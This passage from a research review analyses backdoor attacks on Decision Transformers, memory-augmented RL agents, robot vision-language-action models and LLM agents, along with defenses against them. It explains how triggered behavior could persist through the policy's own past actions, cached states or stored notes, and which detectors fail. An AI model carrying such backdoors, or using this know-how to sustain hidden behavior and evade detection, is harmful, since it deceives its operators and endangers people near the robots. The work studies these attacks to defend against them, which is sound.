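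An earlier attack supports this explanation. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the steps in offline datasets by adding a trigger, substituting a bad action and recording a high reward for it. One of the nine algorithms they attacked was behavioral cloning, which imitates recorded actions and ignores rewards. In Hopper, a 20-step trigger reduced that policy's score from 3,544 to 699. The high reward can't have contributed to this drop, so the altered actions must have been enough.

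### Results on three architectures

Dai and colleagues tested the attack on the Decision Transformer and two related models. *Graph Decision Transformer* (2023) represents the input sequence as a graph of causal relations between its items. Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with fixed filters that combine neighboring tokens.

To measure attack success, the researchers showed the trigger for one step in each of 100 episodes. An attack counted as successful if every number in the policy's action was close enough to the target. Normal performance is the backdoored policy's score without the trigger, as a share of the clean policy's score. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

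combined score = 2 × success × performance / (success + performance).

It is high only if both are high. The table shows averages over six tasks, three target actions and three training runs.

| Architecture | Attack success | Normal performance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.713 | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Graph Decision Transformer | 0.631 | 0.947 | 0.640 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 0.814 | 0.948 | 0.814 |
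| Average | 0.719 | 0.914 | 0.701 |

The BAFFLE method reached an average attack success of only 0.369 on the same models, although it poisoned 10% of the data.

Results varied widely around the average of 0.719. The attack worked in 97.9% of episodes when the target was to set every motor command to its maximum, but in only 55% when the commands had to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The maximum is an easier target, presumably because the policy can't overshoot it. The choice of sensor readings also mattered. On HalfCheetah, the attack succeeded 91.5% of the time with one set of three readings and never with another.

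### Persistence for up to 15 steps

For the persistent version, Dai and colleagues show the trigger for one step and want the policy to repeat the target action for the next k steps. They use the easiest target, which sets all commands to maximum. The table gives the combined scores.

| k | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
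| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

Longer persistence lowered the score only slightly. Between k = 0 and k = 15, it fell by 0.042 in Hopper, 0.024 in HalfCheetah and 0.020 in Walker2d. The decline was steady only in HalfCheetah. In Walker2d the score was lowest at k = 5 and then improved, while in Hopper it was lowest at k = 10. If the policy's memory of the trigger were fading, the scores should have kept falling as k increased. The variation probably reflects how well each training run went, although Dai and colleagues do not explain it.

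The combined score sets a minimum for both attack success and normal performance, but it does not show how much each contributed to a drop. Neither measure can exceed 1, so a combined score of 0.847 means each was at least 0.847 / (2 − 0.847), or 0.73. For Walker2d at k = 15, the minimum is 0.95.

These minimums are less informative than they look because the paper does not explain how the researchers scored a persistent attack. They may have required the target action at all k steps or only at the last one. They also don't report whether the policy returned to normal after k steps, so a policy that kept taking the target action for longer could have scored just as well.

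They also do not state which of the three architectures they used, or how they changed the training to produce persistence. The architecture matters because the three differ in their access to old steps. Kim and colleagues plotted the attention weights of a Decision Transformer trained on Hopper and found that the weights were spread over all 20 steps, so the model can easily attend to a trigger from 15 steps ago.

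In Decision ConvFormer, each filter covers only the current step and the one before it. Stacking layers extends this reach, but only to five steps back with three layers, the number used in the original Decision Transformer. Kim and colleagues chose short filters because the next state in these tasks depends mainly on the current one. If Dai and colleagues used this architecture with three layers, the policy couldn't have responded directly to a trigger from 10 or 15 steps earlier, even though the trigger was still in the window. The information would have had to reach the policy through something more recent, such as its own actions.

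### Where the window ends

Dai and colleagues state that the context window limits how long the behavior can last, because the backdoor deactivates once the trigger leaves the window. They put the maximum duration at fewer than 20 steps.

Suppose the trigger appears at step 100 and K = 20.

| Current step | Steps in the window | Is the trigger in the input? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81–100 | yes, in the current observation |
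| 101 | 82–101 | yes, one step back |
| 115 | 96–115 | yes, 15 steps back |
| 119 | 100–119 | yes, in the oldest position |
| 120 | 101–120 | no |

The trigger can directly affect 20 actions, the one at step 100 and the 19 that follow. The longest test, with k = 15, stopped four steps short of this limit, so the claim that the backdoor deactivates is inferred from the architecture rather than measured.

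The same limit applies to delayed behavior. With a 20-step window, the car that sees a card at step 2 could still turn left at a junction at step 21. At step 22, the card would no longer be in its input, so it would turn right.

Twenty steps can still be enough to do serious harm. Dai and colleagues also tested their ordinary backdoor with longer triggers. The policy kept 77% of its normal score when the trigger lasted five steps, but only 2% when it lasted ten. The 2% score suggests that the trigger came early in the episode and that the robot fell and never got up. A persistent backdoor with k = 10 would force about as many bad actions as the ten-step trigger, but after a single triggered step.

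Bad actions also do more damage when they are consecutive than when they are spread out. Gong and colleagues compared a trigger that lasted for 20 steps with 20 one-step triggers at regular intervals. The continuous trigger reduced the average score by 63% in Hopper, 54% in HalfCheetah and 65% in Walker2d, compared with 28%, 13% and 15% for the spaced triggers. Those policies were not transformers, and the attacker had to keep the trigger in place. If the triggered behavior persisted on its own, one triggered step could produce the same kind of unbroken run of bad actions.

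### Looking up the trigger

In these experiments, the trigger is no longer in the current observation, but it is still in the context window that the policy receives as input. The transformer can attend to the trigger at every step, so it does not have to store a record of it, as a recurrent policy with a latch does.

A timed attack is easier with a transformer because it can look up the trigger in its context. Each token includes information about its step number, so the network can work out how long ago the trigger appeared and stop the triggered behavior after k steps. In Yu and colleagues' scheduling attack, the LSTM had to track the elapsed time itself.

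The attack is also easier to undo because past observations stay in the input, as in the mobile-network policy that Uddin and colleagues defended. A detector that misses the trigger at first can still find and replace it during the next 19 steps.

The policy's only input is the window. In the same-observations test, two copies of the policy that receive identical states, returns-to-go and past actions for 20 steps must therefore have identical action probabilities afterward, whatever happened earlier. In a real deployment, the past actions would differ, and this could allow the behavior to continue.

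### Could the policy's own actions carry the behavior further?

At step 120 in the example above, the trigger is gone, but the window contains the policy's 19 actions from steps 101 to 119. If the policy has been repeating the target action, all 19 are target actions. A policy that repeats the actions in its window would choose the target action again at step 120. That action would then be in the window at step 121, and so on for the rest of the episode.

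The simplest version of this relay needs only the most recent action. The policy chooses the target action if it observes the trigger or its last action was the target action. This is the same rule as the recurrent car's, m_t = max(m_{t−1}, c_t), with the last action serving as m_{t−1}. The list of past actions therefore acts as a latch, even though the network has no hidden state.

*Online Decision Transformer* (2022) calls the Decision Transformer an autoregressive model of order K, meaning that each output depends directly on only the latest K steps. An event can still affect outputs long after it leaves this window, because each output becomes part of later inputs.

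A relay works best if the policy almost never chooses the target action normally. Otherwise a single normal action could set off the behavior by accident. Setting every motor to its maximum is probably rare enough. A careful attacker might instead mark otherwise normal actions with a tiny offset in one motor command. The car could then drive normally for 50 steps, passing the mark along, and still turn left at the junction.

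Some evidence suggests that these models use their past actions in a similar way. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that their Atari policies did much worse with a window of one step. In Breakout, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9, measured relative to a professional player's. They suggest that the training data mixes runs from many policies and that the context helps the transformer identify which one to imitate. A model that had learned to do this might treat a series of target actions as a sign to continue them. But their explanation is only a hypothesis, and they did not study backdoors.

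Whether Dai and colleagues' policies learned a relay depends on which actions the training data showed between the trigger and the target action, which they don't report. To teach persistence, they presumably put the trigger into the state k steps before the one where the policy should choose the target action. If they left the recorded actions in between unchanged, the policy saw only normal actions after the trigger, so it had to look up the trigger itself and had no reason to learn a relay. If they replaced those actions with the target action, the policy could learn to rely on either the trigger or its own recent actions. Those recent actions might then keep the behavior going past step 119, whether or not the attacker intended it.

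The return-to-go could also retain a trace of the target behavior after those steps have left the context window. Suppose a Hopper policy starts with a return-to-go of 3,600 and normally earns 3 points per step. After 200 steps, the return-to-go should be about 3,000. If the robot earned nothing during 20 steps of target behavior, it would be about 3,060 instead, and the gap of 60 would remain for the rest of the episode. The network also receives the step number, so it could in principle detect the gap. The signal would be unreliable, because any stumble would have a similar effect.

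No published test covers any of these routes. Dai and colleagues' experiments with longer and repeated triggers put the trigger back into the input each time, so they can't show whether the behavior would continue without it. A simple, direct test would be to show the trigger once and record the policy's actions for at least 40 more steps. If the target action continued past the 19th step, a researcher could replace the past actions in the window with normal ones and check whether the behavior stopped.

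Another useful test would be to put target actions into the context window of a policy that had never received the trigger. If the policy then chose the target action itself, and a clean policy did not, target actions in the window would be enough to sustain the behavior. A tester who only suspected what the target action was could run this test without knowing the trigger.

### Which defenses worked?

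Dai and colleagues tested several defenses on a backdoored Decision Transformer. The backdoor's target action was again all motor commands at maximum. The table shows the results for defenses meant to remove the backdoor or block the trigger. The pruning results are for the highest rate tested, 20% of the units.

| Defense | Attack success afterwards | Normal performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
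| Removing the units that respond most to the trigger | 0.333 | 0.379 |
| Removing the units with the smallest weights | 1.000 | 0.290 |
| Projecting states onto a safe subspace | 0 to 0.333 | 0.010 to 0.161 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 clean runs (HalfCheetah only) | 0.040 | 0.917 |

Only fine-tuning stopped most attacks and left a useful policy. It took 10,000 training steps, a tenth of the original training. Bharti and colleagues' projection usually blocked the trigger, but it also removed information the robot needed to move.

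Two detectors did poorly. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of unusual internal values, found no triggers. Dai and colleagues explain that the network's internal values vary so much between states, actions and returns that they hide the trigger's effect. Spectral analysis, which flags internal values that deviate from a normal pattern, caught every trigger in HalfCheetah with 3% false alarms at the best threshold, but at most 1% of triggers in Hopper and Walker2d.

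The success of fine-tuning contrasts with Gong and colleagues' results. They also fine-tuned for a tenth of the original training, but their policies' scores with the trigger present changed by only 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% in four tasks. One possible reason is that a backdoor added with little training also takes little training to remove. Gong and colleagues' backdoor was part of the original training and used 10% of the data, while Dai and colleagues added theirs afterwards with ten runs.

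The two groups also measured different things. Gong and colleagues measured how much the attack lowered the policy's score, while Dai and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if any motor command was too far from the target. After fine-tuning, the triggered actions were still close to the target action, but not close enough to count as a successful attack. They could still make a robot fall, so an attack success of 0.040 may overstate how much safer the policy became.

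These tests used the ordinary backdoor, with one triggered step and one target action, so they do not show whether fine-tuning also removes the persistent version. A user could try a simpler remedy for that version by shortening the window. *Online Decision Transformer* notes that the window can be shorter in deployment than in training. With a window of five steps, a trigger could directly affect only five actions. The user could also empty the window occasionally, which would remove both the trigger and any target actions that might pass on its effect.

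The loss in performance from a short window would depend on the task. A walking robot's current sensor readings include its position and speed, so it may need little history, although Kim and colleagues found that Decision Transformers trained with shorter windows performed worse. In a task like Ashcraft and colleagues' ball-and-key corridor, a short window would also remove the observation the agent needs to choose the right object.

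## What do longer contexts and added memory change?

Longer contexts and added memory could let a transformer policy continue the target behavior well beyond the 20-step window that limits TrojanTO's backdoor. Clean agents with such memories can recall a cue they saw once, after up to 128 steps in most tests and after a million in one. Few studies have tested whether a backdoor would last as long. No robot-model study seems to have removed the trigger and checked whether the behavior continues, and the tests on language models cover either a gap of one turn or agents that store notes.

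### How long could a trace last?

The simplest change is a longer context window. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a robot model that receives its camera history directly as video. A minute of history takes about 5,600 tokens and the window holds 262,000, so a full window could cover about 47 minutes. A trigger in one recorded frame could stay in the input for that long, until the window moved past it, unless a defender deleted the frame earlier.

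Long windows take a lot of time and memory to process, so many designs keep fewer frames. *HAMLET* (2025) reports that simply adding eight past frames to a robot model's input made each decision take about 2.4 times as long and use seven times the memory. *Mem4Act* (2026) instead uses a sample of 128 or 164 past frames. If a camera records 1,800 frames in a minute and the policy keeps 164 evenly spaced ones, a one-frame trigger has a 9% chance of being in the sample.

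A policy can also cache its internal states from earlier steps. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a three-layer transformer in which each layer attends to the latest 40 steps. Suppose a trigger appears at step 100. The first layer can read it through step 139. The second layer can read the first layer's result for step 139 through step 178, and the third can read the second's result for step 178 through step 217. The trigger can therefore affect actions up to 117 steps later.

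Cached states can carry a trace forward by at most roughly the number of layers times the length of the window or segment. The actual reach may be shorter, because each layer has to learn during training to pass the trace on. After step 217, no layers remain to pass it on, and only something outside the cache, such as the policy's own actions, could carry it further. The Decision Transformer keeps no such cache, so it doesn't gain this extra reach.

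A recurrent or state-space layer has no such cutoff. In its simplest form, a state-space layer updates a stored value by h_t = a·h_{t−1} + b·x_t, where x_t is the new input and a and b are fixed numbers. With a = 0.999, half of a trace remains after 693 steps. The trace always fades in this simple layer because the layer can't latch, but an LSTM or GRU can hold a trace indefinitely. Later inputs or a reset can erase the trace in either case.

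In Wang, Xue and colleagues' main design, the policy reads a window of up to 32 recent steps exactly and carries older information in a recurrent memory of four vectors. After every 32 steps, the network rewrites the memory using its old contents and the recent steps, then discards those steps. To last through a 4,000-step run, a trace has to survive 124 rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the trace, the trace has a 29% chance of lasting to the end. At 99.9% per rewrite, the chance is 88%.

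Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, give each layer a set of memory slots. After each segment of the episode, the layer updates only the slot that has gone longest without a change. Once all the slots are full, the new value replaces a fraction λ of the old one. With M slots and segments of L steps, the half-life of the old content is

M × L × ln 2 / −ln(1 − λ).

With 8 slots, 10-step segments and λ = 0.1, a stored cue has a half-life of 526 steps. With λ = 0.5, the half-life is 80 steps. A cue can last longer than these figures suggest, because the network calculates each new value partly from the slot's old content and can copy the cue forward.

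Notes stored outside the network have no built-in time limit. If an agent's sessions last 200 steps and each starts with an empty context, a note from the first session is still available in the tenth, at least 1,600 steps later. The trace disappears if someone deletes the note or the agent leaves it out of a later summary, and it has no effect if the agent doesn't retrieve it. An agent that writes one note per session and reads only the latest 20 would read the first note for the last time in session 21.

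### How long do clean agents remember?

The clearest measurements come from the T-Maze, the same kind of corridor task that Lambrechts and colleagues used. An agent that forgets the cue it saw at the start has to guess which way to turn, and it guesses correctly about half the time. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) compared an LSTM with Gated Transformer-XL, a transformer that caches states from earlier segments. The table combines its results with those of three other studies.

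| Agent | Length of corridor or delay | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, 5-step window | 6 steps | failed | *Decision Titan* |
| Same window with added long-term memory | 6 steps | solved | *Decision Titan* |
| Gated Transformer-XL | up to 10 cells | 43–57% | Shchendrigin and colleagues |
| LSTM | up to 10 cells | 100% | Shchendrigin and colleagues |
| Transformer with full history | 128 cells | 100% | Wang, Xue and colleagues |
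| GRU | 128 cells | 100% | Wang, Xue and colleagues |
| Transformer with rewritten summary | 128 cells | 100% | Wang, Xue and colleagues |
| ELMUR, 10-step window | up to 1,000,000 steps | 100% | Cherepanov and colleagues |

A perfect score means the agent's limit is at least the length tested and could be much higher. The studies also trained their agents differently, so the table is not a ranking.

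Gated Transformer-XL failed even though its context was longer than the episode and always contained the cue. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that its training was unstable when rewards were rare. In a simple grid task with regular rewards, the ranking reversed, and the transformer succeeded every time while the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time. A policy therefore does not always learn to use a cue that is in its context.

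Policies can also lose this ability in longer runs. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained agents on two 500-step tasks and then ran them for 4,000 steps. In one task the agent repeatedly looks for a hidden key and door in a dark room, and in the other it looks for goals in a maze. The table shows results for the last 500 steps.

| Agent | Doors opened | Maze goals reached | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
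| Transformer with rewritten summary | 46.0 | 26.6 | 250 KB |
| GRU | 40.6 | 19.1 | 3.1 KB |
| Transformer with full history | 28.2 | 0.8 | 24.6 MB |
| Transformer with 40-step window | 4.9 | 2.6 | 246 KB |

The full-history transformer did badly in the maze even though its cache still held every earlier step. Clearing the cache between attempts didn't prevent the decline, so the amount of stored history can't be the whole explanation. By then the agent had also gone far beyond the episode length it was trained on. A backdoor in such a policy might stop working during a long run even if the trigger is still in the context.

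These long runs don't show how long an agent remembers a single event, because the agent can find the key again on each attempt. For a cue that appears only once, Wang, Xue and colleagues' evidence goes only as far as the 128-cell corridor, where the summary is rewritten just three or four times.

ELMUR's million-step result is much stronger evidence, especially since the training episodes covered only three 10-step segments. But little else happens in the corridor that could take up memory. In simulated robot-arm tasks that require remembering a color, ELMUR's success rate was 89% with three colors, but only 19% with five and 23% with nine. The Decision Transformer scored 7% or less in all three. Robot memory has improved since then, and *ActMem* (2026) reports an average success rate of 73.8% on tasks from the same collection.

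*Memo* (2025) found that agents that repeatedly rewrote a single summary typically needed much more training than agents that kept all their summaries, because the error signal had to travel back through many rewrites. An attacker would probably also need more training to make a backdoor last through those rewrites.

### Why cue recall is weak evidence about backdoors

A T-Maze score shows how long an architecture can keep information when training rewards it for doing so, because every episode contains a cue and the reward depends on remembering it. Training does not reward a clean policy for remembering an attacker's trigger. Even a backdoored policy may forget the trigger unless the attacker also trains it on the steps that follow, as the TrojanWorld results showed.

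The T-Maze cue also arrives at a fixed time, when the policy has little else to remember. A trigger can appear in the middle of a task, when the policy is using its memory for something else. Shchendrigin and colleagues tested competition between old and new cues in an endless maze, where each corridor brings a new cue that replaces the last. The LSTM was perfect or nearly perfect in most versions. An agent that is good at discarding old cues might also discard its memory of the trigger, unless it is trained to treat the two differently.

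A harder test required agents to keep some information while updating the rest. They had to visit three colored cubes in turn, while cubes sometimes jumped to new positions. Every agent, including the LSTM, scored zero. The task also required navigation and some inference, so memory may not have been the only problem. But a persistent backdoor in a busy environment needs this kind of selective memory, which a single-cue corridor does not test.

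Failing to recall a cue doesn't rule out persistence either, because a backdoored policy's own actions might carry evidence of the trigger forward to later steps. Nothing in the six-step test called for the Decision Transformer to do this, since the correct actions before the turn were presumably the same for both cues.

### Robot models that act from vision and language

Most vision-language-action models have no memory of earlier images. *TempoFit* (2026) describes the standard design, which processes only the current image and the instruction at each decision. In such a model, the behavior caused by a backdoor should stop soon after the trigger disappears, unless the surroundings or the robot's position sustain it.

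A trigger's effect can still last for dozens of actions, because many of these models predict a chunk of actions and carry them all out before processing another image. With a chunk of 50, a trigger that is visible only in the first image can determine all 50 actions. The effect lasts because the robot is committed to an old decision, so it ends at the next prediction unless the robot is by then in a position it can't recover from.

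*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor that exploits this commitment, using two robot models on simulated manipulation tasks. The trigger spoiled 93.2% of normally successful runs for one model and 92.7% for the other. The attack became substantially more effective when the chunk grew from one action to four, and larger chunks added less. Small errors add up when the robot can't correct them, so a deviation of 1 mm per action becomes 5 cm over 50 actions.

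These success rates may not carry over to other models. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* reports that the attack never succeeded when reproduced on a different robot model at the same 2% poisoning rate. The model probably did not learn the backdoor from so little poisoned data.

The same paper measured how much of a 50-action chunk followed the target behavior in its own attacks, and found 75.9% for one version and 66.7% for another. The paper presents this as behavior that persists beyond the first step, but each chunk comes from a single prediction. The researchers also supplied the trigger at every step of the poisoned episodes, so the result provides no evidence of memory. *AttackVLA* (2025) likewise describes a long target sequence that the robot model carries out when the trigger is present.

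*BEAT* is the closest test of an embodied agent. Its household agents receive the current image and a text history of their actions and the resulting feedback, but no earlier images. With two open models, the attack succeeded in 59% to 81% of test scenarios, depending on the model and the household simulator. In successful attacks, the agent completed the attacker's plan in about nine steps.

The trigger object may well have left the image during some of those steps, but the published results don't separate the steps with and without it in view. The attacker's goal also involved moving the trigger object, a knife. Once the agent had picked it up, the text history recorded the pickup, so the agent could have used that record to continue. To isolate the cause, a researcher could hide the object after the agent first saw it, then compare runs with and without the matching history entries.

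### Language-model agents

A language model's context contains the earlier turns of a conversation, so a trigger can remain in its input long after the user has moved on. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that a trigger word in one turn affected the answer in the next turn in 84% to 100% of tests across four models. No one seems to have published a test that places the trigger once in a long conversation and measures its effect after, say, 50 unrelated turns.

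*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes backdoors that activate at a particular turn number, whatever the user wrote earlier, so behavior that starts late in a conversation doesn't always depend on a remembered trigger.

Agents with stored memory can keep a backdoor's state across separate sessions. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that four models completed the attacker's full sequence in 71.7% to 94.7% of runs on average. *EvolvAttack* (Zou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the success rate rose from 0.5% before an agent had built up memory to more than 95% within 100 interactions. A test that starts with clean memory can therefore miss such a backdoor.

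### What can a defender inspect?

Text is the easiest kind of memory to inspect. A defender can read a stored note, search for it, find out when the agent wrote it, and delete it without affecting the rest. BEAT's agents also wrote down reasons for their actions. In one false activation, the agent wrote that it had seen a knife and that this satisfied a "KNIFE law", an explanation that a simple text search could have found.

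The same agents' internal values revealed much less. BEAT clustered the values in the model's last layer to try to separate backdoored actions from normal ones. This caught 45% of the backdoored actions and wrongly flagged 35% of the normal ones.

A trigger can be hard to recognize even in readable text. A single ordinary word in a long conversation would not stand out, and a summary might preserve the trigger's effect in different words. A defender who has already found a suspicious action can search for its cause by replaying the history with parts removed, as with a log of observations. If one of 164 stored frames is responsible, removing half of the remaining candidates each time identifies it in about eight replays, provided that nothing else in the history is enough to cause the action.

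Cached states are vectors, but each belongs to a known step, so a defender can remove the state for a suspicious frame. That may not be enough, because later states may already contain information from that frame. It is safer to recalculate the later states from the recorded observations with the frame left out. ELMUR also stores the time of each slot's last update, but this doesn't show what the slot contains.

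A hidden state has no such labels. Wang, Xue and colleagues' GRU agent stores about 3.1 KB, or fewer than 800 numbers, and all of them can change at every step. Researchers can read this kind of memory when they know what to look for. A linear read-out of the four-vector summary recovered the counts in a card task almost perfectly, and the position of the hidden key fairly well. But the researchers had the correct answers to train the read-out with, whereas a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no examples to label.

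Another of their experiments avoids this problem by moving a memory instead of reading it. When they copied the summary from one task into a run of another, the agent tended to start its next attempt by going to where the key had been in the original task. A defender could similarly copy the memory from a suspicious run into a fresh run of the same task, and copy one from an ordinary run as a control. If only the suspicious memory made the agent pursue a different goal, the cause would have to be in that memory.

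Erasing the summary badly hurts performance, as other state resets do. When Wang, Xue and colleagues cleared it at every rewrite, their agent could no longer use the cue in the T-Maze, and in the card task it did worse than an agent trained without a lasting memory. Restoring an earlier summary and replaying the observations since then would do less damage, as it would for a hidden state. Each summary takes about 4 KB, so a defender could save all 124 from a 4,000-step run in about half a megabyte.
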